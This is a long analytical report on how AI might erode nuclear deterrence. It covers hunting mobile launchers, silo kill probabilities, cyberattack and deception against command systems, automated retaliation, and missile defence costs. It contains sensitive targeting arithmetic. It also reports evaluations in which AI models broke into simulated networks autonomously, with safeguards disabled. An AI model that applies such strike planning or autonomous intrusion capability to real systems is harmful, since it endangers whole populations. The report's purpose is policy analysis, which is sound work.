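FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes a competition in which each improvement in mobile launchers prompts a response in the systems that hunt them, and vice versa. On land, most of the defender's responses are inexpensive.

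Cloth and netting hide a vehicle from cameras but not from radar. 38 North's *SAR Imagery Reveals the Presence of Concealed Submarine* (2020) showed a North Korean submarine beneath a dockside awning that hid it in ordinary satellite photographs. Metal mesh blocks radar, just as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves, but cameras can see through it. Pimpale suggests covering a few hundred miles of remote government road with mesh and laying opaque fabric on top. He thinks this would hide vehicles from both radar and camera satellites and could be ready within weeks or months.

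A defender can also use decoys to multiply the targets. If each of 100 launchers had nine convincing decoys, an attacker who could not tell them apart would face 1,000 targets. Firing seven warheads at each would take 7,000, more than any state has. But good decoys need drivers, guards and support vehicles that behave like the real ones.

Disguising the launcher as something else may be cheaper. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile intercontinental missile that would travel in a vehicle that looked just like a common articulated truck. Fetter and Sankaran say that even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real trucks on Soviet roads. Against such a disguise, the detector in the example above, with its 99 per cent success rate, would do no better than guessing. But the missile has to fit inside an ordinary truck, which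 rules out the large missiles that Russia and China use now.

Jamming can spoil radar images too, although a jammer gives away its own position, so the defender would need decoy jammers as well.

MacDonald concludes that space radar is unlikely to seriously threaten mobile missiles, because such countermeasures are cheap or already available. Pimpale agrees that the countermeasures work but thinks an attacker could hide its sensors until it was too late for the defender to respond, an argument he also makes about submarines. However, the Space Force has publicised its intention to track moving vehicles from orbit, which is hard to reconcile with such secrecy.

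### Searching from closer in

Tunnels would make the attacker rely more on other sensors. Satellites can locate a radio transmitter by comparing its signal at several points, so a launcher that reports to headquarters by radio risks revealing its position. Crews can use buried cables or very short transmissions instead. Fetter and Sankaran add that generative AI could produce convincing radio traffic for hundreds of false transmitters for every real one.

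Pimpale proposes a laser satellite that would detect exhaust gases seeping through the mesh. Existing satellites measure methane from industrial sites, but picking out one truck's exhaust would need much more powerful lasers and more sensitive detectors. The defender could seal and ventilate the tunnel, use electric vehicles, or drive ordinary trucks through it to produce misleading readings.

Ground sensors disguised as rocks could listen or watch for launchers even in a sealed tunnel. An agent would have to place them, and guards who found one would search the whole route. Hackers could also get occasional sightings on public roads by breaking into networks that store dashboard camera video. Drones can look more closely than satellites, but Pimpale thinks dozens would have to fly deep inside a country with strong air defences. Most would arrive too late if sent after an attack had begun,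 and sending them earlier could reveal the attack.

Each step has a drawback for the defender. Pimpale points out that a state whose launchers never left a network of sealed tunnels would lose much of the benefit of mobile missiles, which is that they can use any road. It would instead have an expensive fixed installation, like the shelter networks the United States considered for its MX missile and abandoned in the 1980s. An attacker would still have to destroy hundreds of miles of tunnel.

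### Deceiving the software

A defender could also attack the recognition software. *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018) summarises a paper by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND, who warned that better sensors might expose mobile missiles to attack. Lohn also cautioned that governments might adopt AI before it was mature, or that an enemy might subvert it. Geist noted that an American project in the 1980s had already tried to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans.

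Researchers have since shown how such subversion could work. A recognition network relies on statistical patterns that may mean nothing to a person, so a specially designed pattern can make it misidentify an object. Experimenters have hidden cars from aerial-photograph analysis software by putting printed patterns on or around them. A defender trying to fool radar would have to use metal reflectors or absorbent material instead of ink.

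These tricks work best when their designer has a copy of the software, which a nuclear power would guard closely. The attacker could also retrain the software after learning of a trick. But Fetter and Sankaran observe that a defender may never use all its countermeasures in a peacetime exercise, so the attacker would have no examples of the unused ones to train on. The attacker would have time to retrain the software during a long conventional war, but not during an attack meant to finish within an hour.

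### The odds of destroying a silo

Because a silo cannot move, the attacker's chances depend on how close a warhead lands. Half of all warheads land within the median miss distance, which engineers call the circular error probable. The lethal radius is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo. For a single warhead,

chance of destroying the silo = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ median miss)²).

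The table uses a lethal radius of 200 metres. The last column allows for missiles that fail by assuming that each of two warheads has a 90 per cent chance of arriving and exploding.

| Median miss | One warhead that works | Two warheads, each 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 400 metres | 16% | 27% |
| 200 metres | 50% | 70% |
| 100 metres | 94% | 98% |
| 50 metres | almost 100% | 99% |

Better accuracy makes a missile much more likely to destroy a silo until its typical miss is well inside the lethal radius. After that, further improvement helps very little, because missile failures are the main reason silos survive.

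Lieber and Press, writing for the Belfer Center, calculate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance today. By the formula, cutting the median miss distance to a fifth would produce the same increase. Inside Science, reporting on the work shortly before publication, gave the modern figure as 80 per cent. If one warhead were fired at each of 200 silos, about 20 would survive at 90 per cent and about 40 at 80 per cent.

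Better accuracy also makes it easier to fire two warheads at the same silo. Cold War planners feared what they called fratricide, in which a warhead that exploded near a silo without destroying it would throw up debris and wreck the next one to arrive. Lieber and Press reply, in Ludvik's summary, that accurate warheads either destroy the silo or fail before they reach it, so a second warhead meets no debris from a near miss.

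### China's new silo fields

China's 320 new silos stand about three kilometres apart, so each would need its own warheads. An attacker using two per silo would need 640. If the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each silo, about three would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be only 4 per cent.

Some of the silos may be empty. If the 150 warheads that Kristensen and Korda assign to them were in 150 separate silos, the attacker would have a 22 per cent chance of destroying every armed silo. Empty silos are also useful decoys, because an attacker that didn't know they were empty would need two warheads to destroy each one, and each costs China only the concrete, steel and digging.

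The calculation assumes that missiles fail independently. A hidden fault shared by a whole class of missile could leave dozens of silos intact, and only a mass launch would rule out such a fault. China could also launch the missiles in its silos before the warheads arrived.

### Smaller warheads and fewer deaths

Accuracy would also let an attacker use smaller warheads. The lethal radius grows with the cube root of the explosive yield, so to keep the same chance of success,

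yield needed = old yield × (new median miss ÷ old median miss)³.

A warhead that lands half as far from a silo needs only one-eighth the explosive power to destroy it. Pimpale writes that a five-kiloton warhead would be enough with a median miss distance of 50 metres, and a 0.3-kiloton warhead with one of 10 to 15 metres.

Those figures are plausible, although the first is optimistic. Suppose a silo can withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch, or about 200 times normal air pressure. By standard blast formulas, a five-kiloton explosion on the ground would destroy it from up to about 58 metres away. With a median miss of 50 metres, one warhead would destroy the silo 60 per cent of the time. A 0.3-kiloton warhead would have a lethal radius of about 22 metres. It would destroy the silo roughly 80 per cent of the time with a median miss of 15 metres, and roughly 97 per cent of the time with a median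 miss of ten.

Smaller warheads are meant to kill fewer people. Pimpale cites a 1986 study of an attack on American silos with half-megaton warheads exploding on the ground. It estimated 100,000 to 200,000 deaths from the immediate effects and between 2.2 million and 14.9 million from fallout, the radioactive dust that forms when a fireball sucks up soil. A weapon that explodes high enough produces little local fallout. Lieber and Press argue that accurate weapons could destroy their targets while creating "virtually no radioactive fallout". Pimpale puts the death toll of a strike with 0.3-kiloton warheads in the tens of thousands.

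A small warhead that explodes high enough to avoid fallout can destroy a silo only if the silo is weak enough. A rule of thumb from American manuals puts the minimum height for avoiding fallout from a five-kiloton explosion at roughly 100 metres, which is more than the 58-metre lethal radius given above. Reflection off the ground strengthens the blast directly below, which makes up some of the difference. Governments keep the strength of their silos secret, so an attacker could not be sure that a strike without fallout would work.

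The claim also depends on accuracy that no intercontinental missile is known to have. Some shorter-range missiles are accurate to 50 metres, according to Pimpale, and AI might improve the software that guides a warhead in its last seconds. Fetter and Sankaran note that the American Pershing II missile already carried a manoeuvring warhead in the 1980s, partly so that it could use a smaller explosive yield.

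Silos are only some of the targets. The same 1986 study estimated that attacks on American bomber bases, which are closer to cities, would kill 4.2 million to 6.7 million people through immediate effects alone. Smaller warheads would reduce that figure but would work badly against moving launchers. By the cube-root rule, a 0.3-kiloton warhead would destroy launchers within only about 430 metres, compared with three kilometres for a 100-kiloton warhead. Covering the 40 kilometres of road that a launcher could reach in half an hour would take 46 of the smaller warheads or seven of the larger ones. To keep deaths low, an attacker would need to know almost exactly where each launcher was; otherwise it would have to use large warheads.

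Conventional weapons would produce no fallout. Ludvik finds that in past crises, leaders who considered destroying a rival's nuclear weapons strongly preferred to use conventional ones. He thinks precise conventional warheads can now destroy even silos. They would have to hit the silo itself, because their blast is too weak to destroy it from tens of metres away.

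## Disabling nuclear command, control and warning

To destroy missiles on the ground, an attacker has to keep the victim from launching them during the half-hour or less before the first warheads explode. Submarines that the attacker cannot find are a harder problem because their crews could retaliate days later, so it would have to keep a valid launch order from ever reaching them.

### From sensor to launch

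*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the American chain of command would respond to a hypothetical attack. Infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket exhaust, and ground radars then confirm that missiles are on the way. Officers hold a series of secure conferences that bring in the president, the defence secretary and senior commanders. The president chooses from a set of prepared options and proves his identity with codes on a card. Staff turn the choice into a short encrypted message and send it by several routes at once. Crews check the message against sealed codes, and no one can launch alone.

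Governments do not publish how long each step takes, so the table is only an illustration. Its first two rows follow the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2025), which reports that Chinese satellites can detect a long-range missile about 90 seconds after launch and that an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. The other times are assumptions. The leader's order comes at 15 minutes, the least time Pimpale thinks leaders would need to assess an attack and respond.

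| Step | What happens | Minutes | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Satellites pick up the rocket exhaust | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Report | An alert reaches the command centre | 2 | 3.5 |
| Decide | Radars confirm, officials confer, the leader chooses | 10 | 13.5 |
| Authorise | The leader proves his or her identity | 1.5 | 15 |
| Transmit | Staff encode and send the order | 2 | 17 |
| Fire | Crews check the order and launch | 2 | 19 |

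Everything except the decision takes nine minutes, so

longest possible decision = flight time − 9 minutes.

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach another continent, which leaves up to 21 minutes to decide how to respond. A missile fired on a low path from a nearby submarine takes about ten minutes, which leaves one minute. Any delay an attacker adds to the other steps in the response reduces the time to decide by the same amount.

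The ten-minute case applies only to targets near the sea. Washington and Beijing are close to the coast, but China's silo field near Hami is more than 2,000 kilometres inland, at the limit of how far a low-flying missile could fly in ten minutes, even if launched from the shoreline. The first missiles could therefore kill a country's leaders well before others reached its most remote silos, which gives an attacker a reason to strike the leaders first.

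### Launch on warning in three countries

The United States does not reveal when it would retaliate. It could launch on confirmed warning of an attack, after the first explosions, or after the attack ended. Hays writes that American plans contain elements of all three, and that the government keeps the choice ambiguous so that no attacker can count on destroying the missiles in their silos.

Russia is more open. Its doctrine lists reliable warning of a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions under which it could use nuclear weapons. In 2018, Vladimir Putin said Russia would begin its response once its warning system had confirmed incoming missiles.

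China long planned to absorb an attack and retaliate afterward. The Pentagon now thinks China is moving to what American officials call an "early warning counterstrike", supported by new radars, satellites and loaded missile silos.

Launch on warning protects silo-based missiles from a surprise attack, but it makes a false alarm far more dangerous. In November 1979, a training tape caused American screens to show a large Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false.

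The main American safeguard is "dual phenomenology", a rule that two different kinds of sensor must agree before officers treat an attack as real. If each of two independent systems raises *r* false alarms a year and each alarm lasts for a fraction *d* of a year, then

simultaneous false alarms per year ≈ 2 × *r*² × *d*.

If each system gave one ten-minute false alarm a year, and the alarms were independent, they would overlap about once in 26,000 years. A fault or intruder in software that handles both sets of data could cause false alarms in both systems at once.

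China may lack this safeguard. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) found that Chinese military researchers want AI to combine data from many sensors into a single verdict, which could make it hard to tell whether two sensors really agreed. It also cites a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, in which the main concern was missing a real attack. This evidence is indirect because China keeps its procedures secret, and Richter and Tom do not claim high confidence.

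### Cyberattack

A nuclear version of the "splendid first cyber strike" that Mitre described would have to blind the warning system or stop launch orders from reaching crews, nationwide and at the right moment.

AI has become much better at breaking into computer networks during 2026. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026)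 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and costing about $50 in computing.

The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still advised organisations to reassess their resilience now. In the tests on real software and hardware described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category.

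A nuclear command system is more isolated, older and more redundant than a company network. Its most important parts have no ordinary connection to the internet. Many American components use analogue technology from the Cold War, and an AI trained on modern software would have seen little like it. The system is also very fragmented. Shanahan, a retired general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems. He adds that many ordinary military networks feed information into nuclear decisions, and those are easier to reach.

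Redundancy is probably the strongest protection, because a crew needs to receive an order only once. If an attacker has a chance *p* of blocking each of *n* independent routes, then

chance that the order gets through = 1 − *p*^*n*.

An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of blocking each of five routes would fail to block all five 41 per cent of the time. With a 99 per cent chance for each route, it would fail about 5 per cent of the time, which is a large risk when failure could mean losing several cities. A weakness common to all the routes would make the attacker's task much easier, as with the warning sensors.

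Some of these protections are weakening. The United States is replacing analogue equipment with digital systems, which Hays expects to be faster and more resilient but open to new kinds of attack. If the new systems share software, a single flaw could affect many of them. Modernisation may also help the defender. AI could find flaws before an enemy does, and could detect a disruption and reroute messages faster than people can.

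AI removes some, but not all, of the obstacles to a large cyberattack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that publicly known cyber operations have almost never had broad, lasting effects because it is hard to predict what an attack will do, secrecy rules divide the people involved, and, above all, experts are scarce. AI agents mainly ease the shortage of experts. For an attack on nuclear command, control and warning, the difficulty of prediction matters most, because an attacker could not rehearse against the real Russian or Chinese system without risking discovery.

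If an intrusion takes five hours, starting it after the missiles have launched would also be far too late. The attacker would need to break in beforehand and stay hidden, perhaps for years, while the defender replaced equipment and changed software. If the defender found the intruder during a crisis, it would have good reason to expect a first strike.

### Deception

An attacker might leave the warning system working and feed it false information. Pimpale suggests that a staged attack that appeared to come from a third party could make leaders hesitate while warheads were falling on their silos. Shanahan worries about faked audio or video of political and military leaders, and about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much, especially when tired or short of time. An officer who had learned to rely on an AI's assessment might report a false alarm as a real attack, which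 Petrov refused to do.

Hendrycks and colleagues list a "fog of war machine" among possible superweapons. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) had earlier used the phrase in *Military Deception* for automated systems that plan deceptions. One method they describe trains one neural network to produce fakes and another to detect them, and both improve by competing. The method has created realistic pictures of people who do not exist, and it could similarly create the radar or radio traces of nonexistent missile launchers. It can also produce images that look like a real scene but contain nothing recognisable. A military that arranged decoys, signals and real equipment to have the same effect might leave an enemy's analysts, human or machine, unable to make sense of their sensor data.

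Karadeniz (2025), reviewing Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes these machines as whole systems of deception that combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and tricks against radar.

Geist thinks fog of war machines would help a state that is hiding its forces more than one that is looking for them. The hider has complete data about its own launchers and submarines, so it can simulate how they look to an enemy and test its deceptions in private. The seeker has incomplete data, some of which the hider has planted. Fog of war machines could therefore protect a nuclear deterrent instead of threatening it.

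Better computers would not necessarily solve the seeker's problem. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) explains two reasons that Geist gives. First, a seeker must decide which reports to distrust, and cannot do so from the reports alone. Second, the work of fitting reports together can grow much faster than the number of reports. If each of ten vehicles might be real or a decoy, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and with 50 vehicles there are more than a quadrillion. Software can avoid checking every combination if it can judge each vehicle separately, but not if every clue about one vehicle changes the odds for the rest.

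Lin, a Stanford researcher who admires the book, adds that the second argument strictly applies only to the worst cases. Real battlefields may be easier, and an approximate answer is often good enough. Approximation is less useful for planning a disarming strike, because missing even a few launchers would be unacceptable. A defender would also try to create the worst case.

The same machines could make both sides more nervous. Geist and Blumenthal expect that states will no longer be able to judge the military balance, and that even an honest attempt at openness might look like a trick. A state hidden by such a machine would be safer from a disarming strike but would know less about what its rival was preparing.

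### Killing the leaders

An attack on a country's leaders prevents retaliation only if nobody else can give a valid order. In the United States, the vice-president would take over from a dead president, followed by the Speaker of the House and others in an order fixed by law. Officers would still have to find out who was alive and reach that person. The delay could leave no time to launch the silo-based missiles before they were hit, but submarines could still retaliate.

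Aircraft help keep the US nuclear command chain working after a strike on the capital. The president can give orders from one aircraft. Another, the E-6B, can send launch commands directly to missile silos and uses a long trailing antenna to send low-frequency signals to submarines under water. These aircraft depend on airfields and refuelling, so an attacker would try to destroy them on the ground.

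A leader can also delegate the decision to launch in advance. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave others authority to launch in various circumstances. British prime ministers write "letters of last resort", which tell submarine captains what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Hays knows of no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar. Delegation makes killing the leaders less useful, but it increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake or without permission.

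The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Once officials had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a more junior officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

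Perimeter makes a combined attack on Russia riskier. Destroying silos with nuclear weapons and cutting off the leadership would meet both conditions the system checks for. The attacker would also have to find and disable Perimeter, and the public description of the system dates from the Cold War.

### When the attack half works

A partial success could be worse for the attacker than doing nothing. If a country's warning satellites suddenly stop working, its leaders have to estimate the chance that a nuclear attack is under way. Their estimate depends heavily on how likely they thought an attack was beforehand. Assume the satellites fail on 90 per cent of days when an attack is coming and on 1 per cent of other days.

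| Chance of attack that day, before the failure | Chance of attack after the failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (peacetime) | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 20 (severe crisis) | 83% |

A failure that engineers would investigate in peacetime could persuade leaders to launch during a crisis. The state would also have lost the sensors that might have shown its leaders they were wrong.

An attacker may threaten nuclear forces without intending to. The American AEHF satellites are meant to carry nuclear orders, but Hays notes that they mostly carry conventional communications. A state fighting a conventional war would therefore have a military reason to disable them, but the United States might take the attack as the first step in a nuclear strike. Ukraine's drone attacks on Russian radars raised the same worry on a smaller scale.

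Cutting communications also leaves the missiles intact. If the victim restored one link an hour later, its surviving crews could fire. Cyberattacks and deception would therefore mainly help an attacker who was ready to destroy the silos and submarines during the confusion.

### Proposals to automate retaliation

If an attacker can kill leaders within ten minutes, one answer is a system that can retaliate without them. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American nuclear strategists, have argued since 2019 that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter attacks on Washington. A guaranteed response would remove the benefit of striking the capital first. It could also calm a crisis in one respect, because a president sure of retaliation would have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning.

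Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that a state might use automation for aggression. In their example, Russia invades Estonia and sets a computer to launch nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. A threat by Russia's leaders to order the launch themselves would be hard to believe, since it would mean Russia's own destruction, but a computer would launch anyway unless it had been programmed to take that into account.

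Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea by presenting the scenario to members of the British parliament and two samples of the public, randomly varying the Russian threat. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than vague ones. Automating the threats sometimes made them more credible still, or made people more willing to give in, but the study describes this evidence as "somewhat inconsistent" across the three samples. The public was also more willing to raise military spending after automated threats than after vague ones. Survey answers are limited evidence of how a government would behave in a real crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend that any state adopt such a system.

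The main objection is that automation removes the person who might notice a mistake. Petrov had no rule for identifying the satellite warning as false, but he doubted that a real American attack would begin with only five missiles. In 2021 a Chinese expert writing in the army's newspaper also argued against automated retaliation, citing false alarms from 1980 and 1983. A dead hand that waited for actual explosions would avoid some false alarms, but it could still misread an accident, a terrorist bomb or a limited strike. It would also give an enemy's hackers a more valuable target than any they have now.

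Governments have so far publicly rejected letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of any such decision, and a US defence law for 2025 states that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying one out. Neither is a binding international agreement. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls a human "in the loop" necessary but not enough, because the leader who makes the final decision may be choosing from a list of options that an algorithm wrote. He proposes "firebreaks" in command systems to block AI actions that lead towards nuclear use. Shanahan would require that leaders know what part AI played in the intelligence and advice they receive.

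How long this restraint lasts may depend on how secure each state feels. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear states confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways. If one state's lead in AI began to threaten its rivals' missiles and leaders, those rivals would have more reason to automate, probably with less reliable AI.

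## Intercepting the missiles that survive

Russia assigns about 2,020 warheads to its land-based missiles and submarines. A first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of them would leave about 100. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) warns that even one warhead exploding over a major American city could kill a million people. An attacker that missed a few weapons would therefore need to defend its own cities by shooting down whatever the victim launched.

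### Boost, midcourse and terminal defence

A long-range missile passes through three phases of flight. The times below come from the American Physical Society and are for a North Korean missile fired at the United States.

| Phase | Length | What helps the defence | What hinders it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost: the engines are burning | 3–5 minutes | The missile is bright, fragile and still carrying all its warheads | Interceptors must already be close to the launch site |
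| Midcourse: warheads coast through space | 20–30 minutes | There is time for several shots, and one base can protect a continent | Light decoys fly exactly like warheads |
| Terminal: warheads re-enter the air | Less than 1 minute | Air slows the decoys and exposes the warheads | Each base protects only a small area |

Hitting a missile in the boost phase can stop all its warheads at once. But a warhead may survive the collision, and it could then fall short and explode in a country not involved in the war.

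### The present American system

Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which began operating in 2004, is the only system that protects the whole United States against long-range missiles. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each is a rocket that releases a "kill vehicle", a small craft that steers itself into the warhead and destroys it by collision.

The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the tests, first fired two interceptors at one intercontinental target in March 2019 and reported a success, according to Defense News' *US agency forecasts cost for missile defense plans over next decade*. Pimpale gives each interceptor a 55 per cent chance of success. Space4Peace's *Hubble, bubble, toil, and trouble* cites 57 per cent from the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which supports the system. Both figures match the test record, which was 11 hits in 20 attempts up to 2019 and 12 in 21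 after another success in December 2023. Space4Peace, which campaigns against such weapons, calls the test targets highly contrived.

If one interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of stopping a warhead, firing four at each warhead would raise the chance to about 96 per cent, provided their failures were unrelated. The 44 interceptors could then engage 11 warheads. Kristensen and Korda count about 12 warheads on a Chinese missile submarine and about 84 on a fully armed Russian one.

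The United States has spent about $400 billion on missile defence over more than 65 years. The American Physical Society concludes that no system has yet proved effective against a realistic attack by intercontinental missiles, and expects American capabilities to stay low for another 15 years. Its study group considered at most ten North Korean missiles, none with multiple or manoeuvring warheads.

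### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much larger system, now called Golden Dome, to stop missiles of every kind from any adversary, including Russia and China. Its most disputed part is a fleet of interceptors in orbit that would attack missiles in the boost phase. The idea goes back to Brilliant Pebbles, a US plan from the 1980s that the government cancelled in 1993.

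The Pentagon's first goal is narrower than what Trump ordered. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, is giving priority to defending against attacks by smaller states and surprise attacks on American leaders. A stage due in 2028 will connect existing defences, and another due in 2035 will add new technology such as directed-energy weapons. The first large tests checked command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

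By August 2026, twelve companies had passed ground tests of parts for the orbiting interceptors, such as propulsion. Flight tests are due to begin in 2027, and the Space Force will pay $126 million to each team that can send an interceptor to a chosen point in space. The program may run short of money before then. Trump asked Congress for another $18 billion for 2027, but in September the Senate majority leader indicated that Congress was unlikely to provide it. Guetlein had already warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress prioritized funding it (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*).

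Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. CBO estimated in May 2026 that a system able to do what Trump ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The two estimates cover different periods and probably different systems, and the Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on its plans.

CBO's report, quoted at length in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, describes a version of Golden Dome with 7,800 interceptors in orbit. They would cost $743 billion over 20 years and could engage only ten missiles at once. CBO found that Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with the forces they have now. It did not examine what either country could do with the forces it had left after a first strike against it.

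### Why most orbiting interceptors are out of position

A satellite in low orbit cannot hover over a missile base. It keeps circling the Earth and spends most of its time over oceans and other countries. When a missile takes off, an interceptor is useful only if it can arrive before the engines stop:

reach = interceptor speed × (burn time − release time).

The release time is how long the defence takes to detect the launch, recognise it as an attack and fire. If the release time is 30 seconds and the missile burns for 190 seconds, the interceptor has 160 seconds to reach the missile while it is still burning. An interceptor that flies at four kilometres a second therefore has a reach of 640 kilometres.

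Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a study for the think tank FPRI, used a model from 1990 to work out how many interceptors this requires. In simplified form,

interceptors in orbit = missiles fired together × sin(latitude) × (2 × Earth's radius ÷ reach)²,

where the latitude is that of the northernmost launch site. For China's silo fields, at about 42 degrees north, the result is roughly 270 interceptors for each missile. Only one of those 270 is close enough at any moment. Twice as many missiles require twice as many interceptors, but halving the reach quadruples the number.

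The table gives Stein and colleagues' results for interceptors with the same speed and release time.

| Missiles fired together | Burn time | Interceptors needed | Initial cost | Replacement each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 fast-burning North Korean missiles | 100 seconds | 5,646 | $24 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 110 missiles from China's densest silo field | 190 seconds | 27,319 | $118 billion | $24 billion |
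| 34 Russian Sarmat missiles | 245 seconds | 2,646 | $11 billion | $2.3 billion |

North Korea may not be able to build the fast-burning missile, which Stein and colleagues included to show how much burn time matters. The Sarmat figure is low because they allowed the interceptors an extra 100 seconds after the engines stopped. The Sarmat may carry ten warheads, and most of them would have separated by the end of that time.

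These numbers are enough for only one shot at each missile, so taking two shots would require twice as many interceptors. Thin air at these heights also drags satellites down within about five years, so CBO estimates that keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take about 30,000 satellites in total.

### The cost-exchange ratio

Cold War critics of missile defence asked what the defender would have to spend each time its opponent added a missile:

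cost-exchange ratio = cost of the extra interceptors ÷ cost of the extra missile.

In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The defender spends ten times as much as the attacker, so it loses a spending race. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would spend one-tenth as much as the attacker and would win.

The ratio starts out far worse for interceptors in orbit, because the defender would need about 250 more interceptors for each missile added to China's densest silo field. Stein and colleagues' figures imply a cost of $4.3 million per interceptor, including launch, so countering one extra missile would cost more than $1 billion.

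A first strike changes this calculation. If the attacker expected to destroy 95 per cent of the missiles in their silos, the victim would have to build 20 more missiles for one more to survive. At an assumed $50 million a missile, both sides would then spend about $1 billion. The victim could do better by spending the money on weapons that are harder to destroy, such as submarines.

### Whether AI could make 100,000 interceptors affordable

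Pimpale estimates that an attacker with a large lead in AI could put 100,000 interceptors in orbit for about $20 billion. He assumes that each weighs a tonne and costs $100,000 to build, and that new reusable rockets launch it for $100 a kilogram. Each interceptor would therefore cost $200,000 to build and launch. The table compares his price with other prices. In every case, a fifth of the fleet needs replacing each year.

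| Price of one interceptor in orbit | Initial cost of 100,000 | Replacement each year |
|---|---|---|
| Pimpale: $200,000 | $20 billion | $4 billion |
| CBO, cut tenfold: $2.2 million | $220 billion | $44 billion |
| Stein and colleagues: $4.3 million | $430 billion | $86 billion |
| CBO: $22 million | $2.2 trillion | $440 billion |

CBO's price is 110 times Pimpale's. Cheaper launches explain little of the gap, since CBO already assumes $500 a kilogram and launch makes up less than 5 per cent of its total. Pimpale starts from official estimates for Brilliant Pebbles, about $1 million apiece in today's money, and expects AI and mass production to cut that by roughly nine-tenths. Nobody ever built Brilliant Pebbles in quantity, and existing interceptors cost much more. The US Navy's ship-launched SM-3 Block IIA costs $27 million to $30 million.

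Pimpale may also overestimate how many interceptors the attacker needs. He allows 10,000 for each missile fired from one place, while CBO's design has 780, with two shots at each target. Suppose the attacker misses one Russian submarine, which fires its 16 missiles together from the far north. By the formula above, two shots at each missile would take about 12,700 interceptors if the missiles burned for 190 seconds, and about 66,300 if they burned for 100. If the submarine paused for a minute between launches, more interceptors would have time to arrive, so the attacker could need fewer in total.

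At a tenth of CBO's price, those two fleets would cost about $28 billion and $146 billion. If AI automated office work but not factories, it might cut the price only threefold, to about $93 billion and $486 billion. Pimpale's $20 billion is implausible for 100,000 interceptors, but a superpower that spends more than $800 billion a year on defence could probably afford enough to cover one missed submarine. The fleet would be much harder to afford if the victim switched to fast-burning missiles.

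### How many warheads get through

Layers of defence multiply. If each layer stops warheads independently of the others,

warheads that get through = warheads fired × share missed by the first layer × share missed by the next.

Against 100 warheads, two layers that each stop 90 per cent let through one on average (100 × 0.1 × 0.1). But as with finding 100 mobile launchers, the chance of stopping all of them is only 0.99^100, or 37 per cent. So if the victim aimed at cities, the attacker would lose at least one nearly two times out of three. The table gives the chance of a perfect defence for different attacks.

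| Warheads fired | Two layers, each 80% | Two layers, each 90% | Three layers, each 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (one Chinese submarine) | 61% | 89% | 99% |
| 84 (one Russian submarine) | 3% | 43% | 92% |
| 100 | 2% | 37% | 90% |

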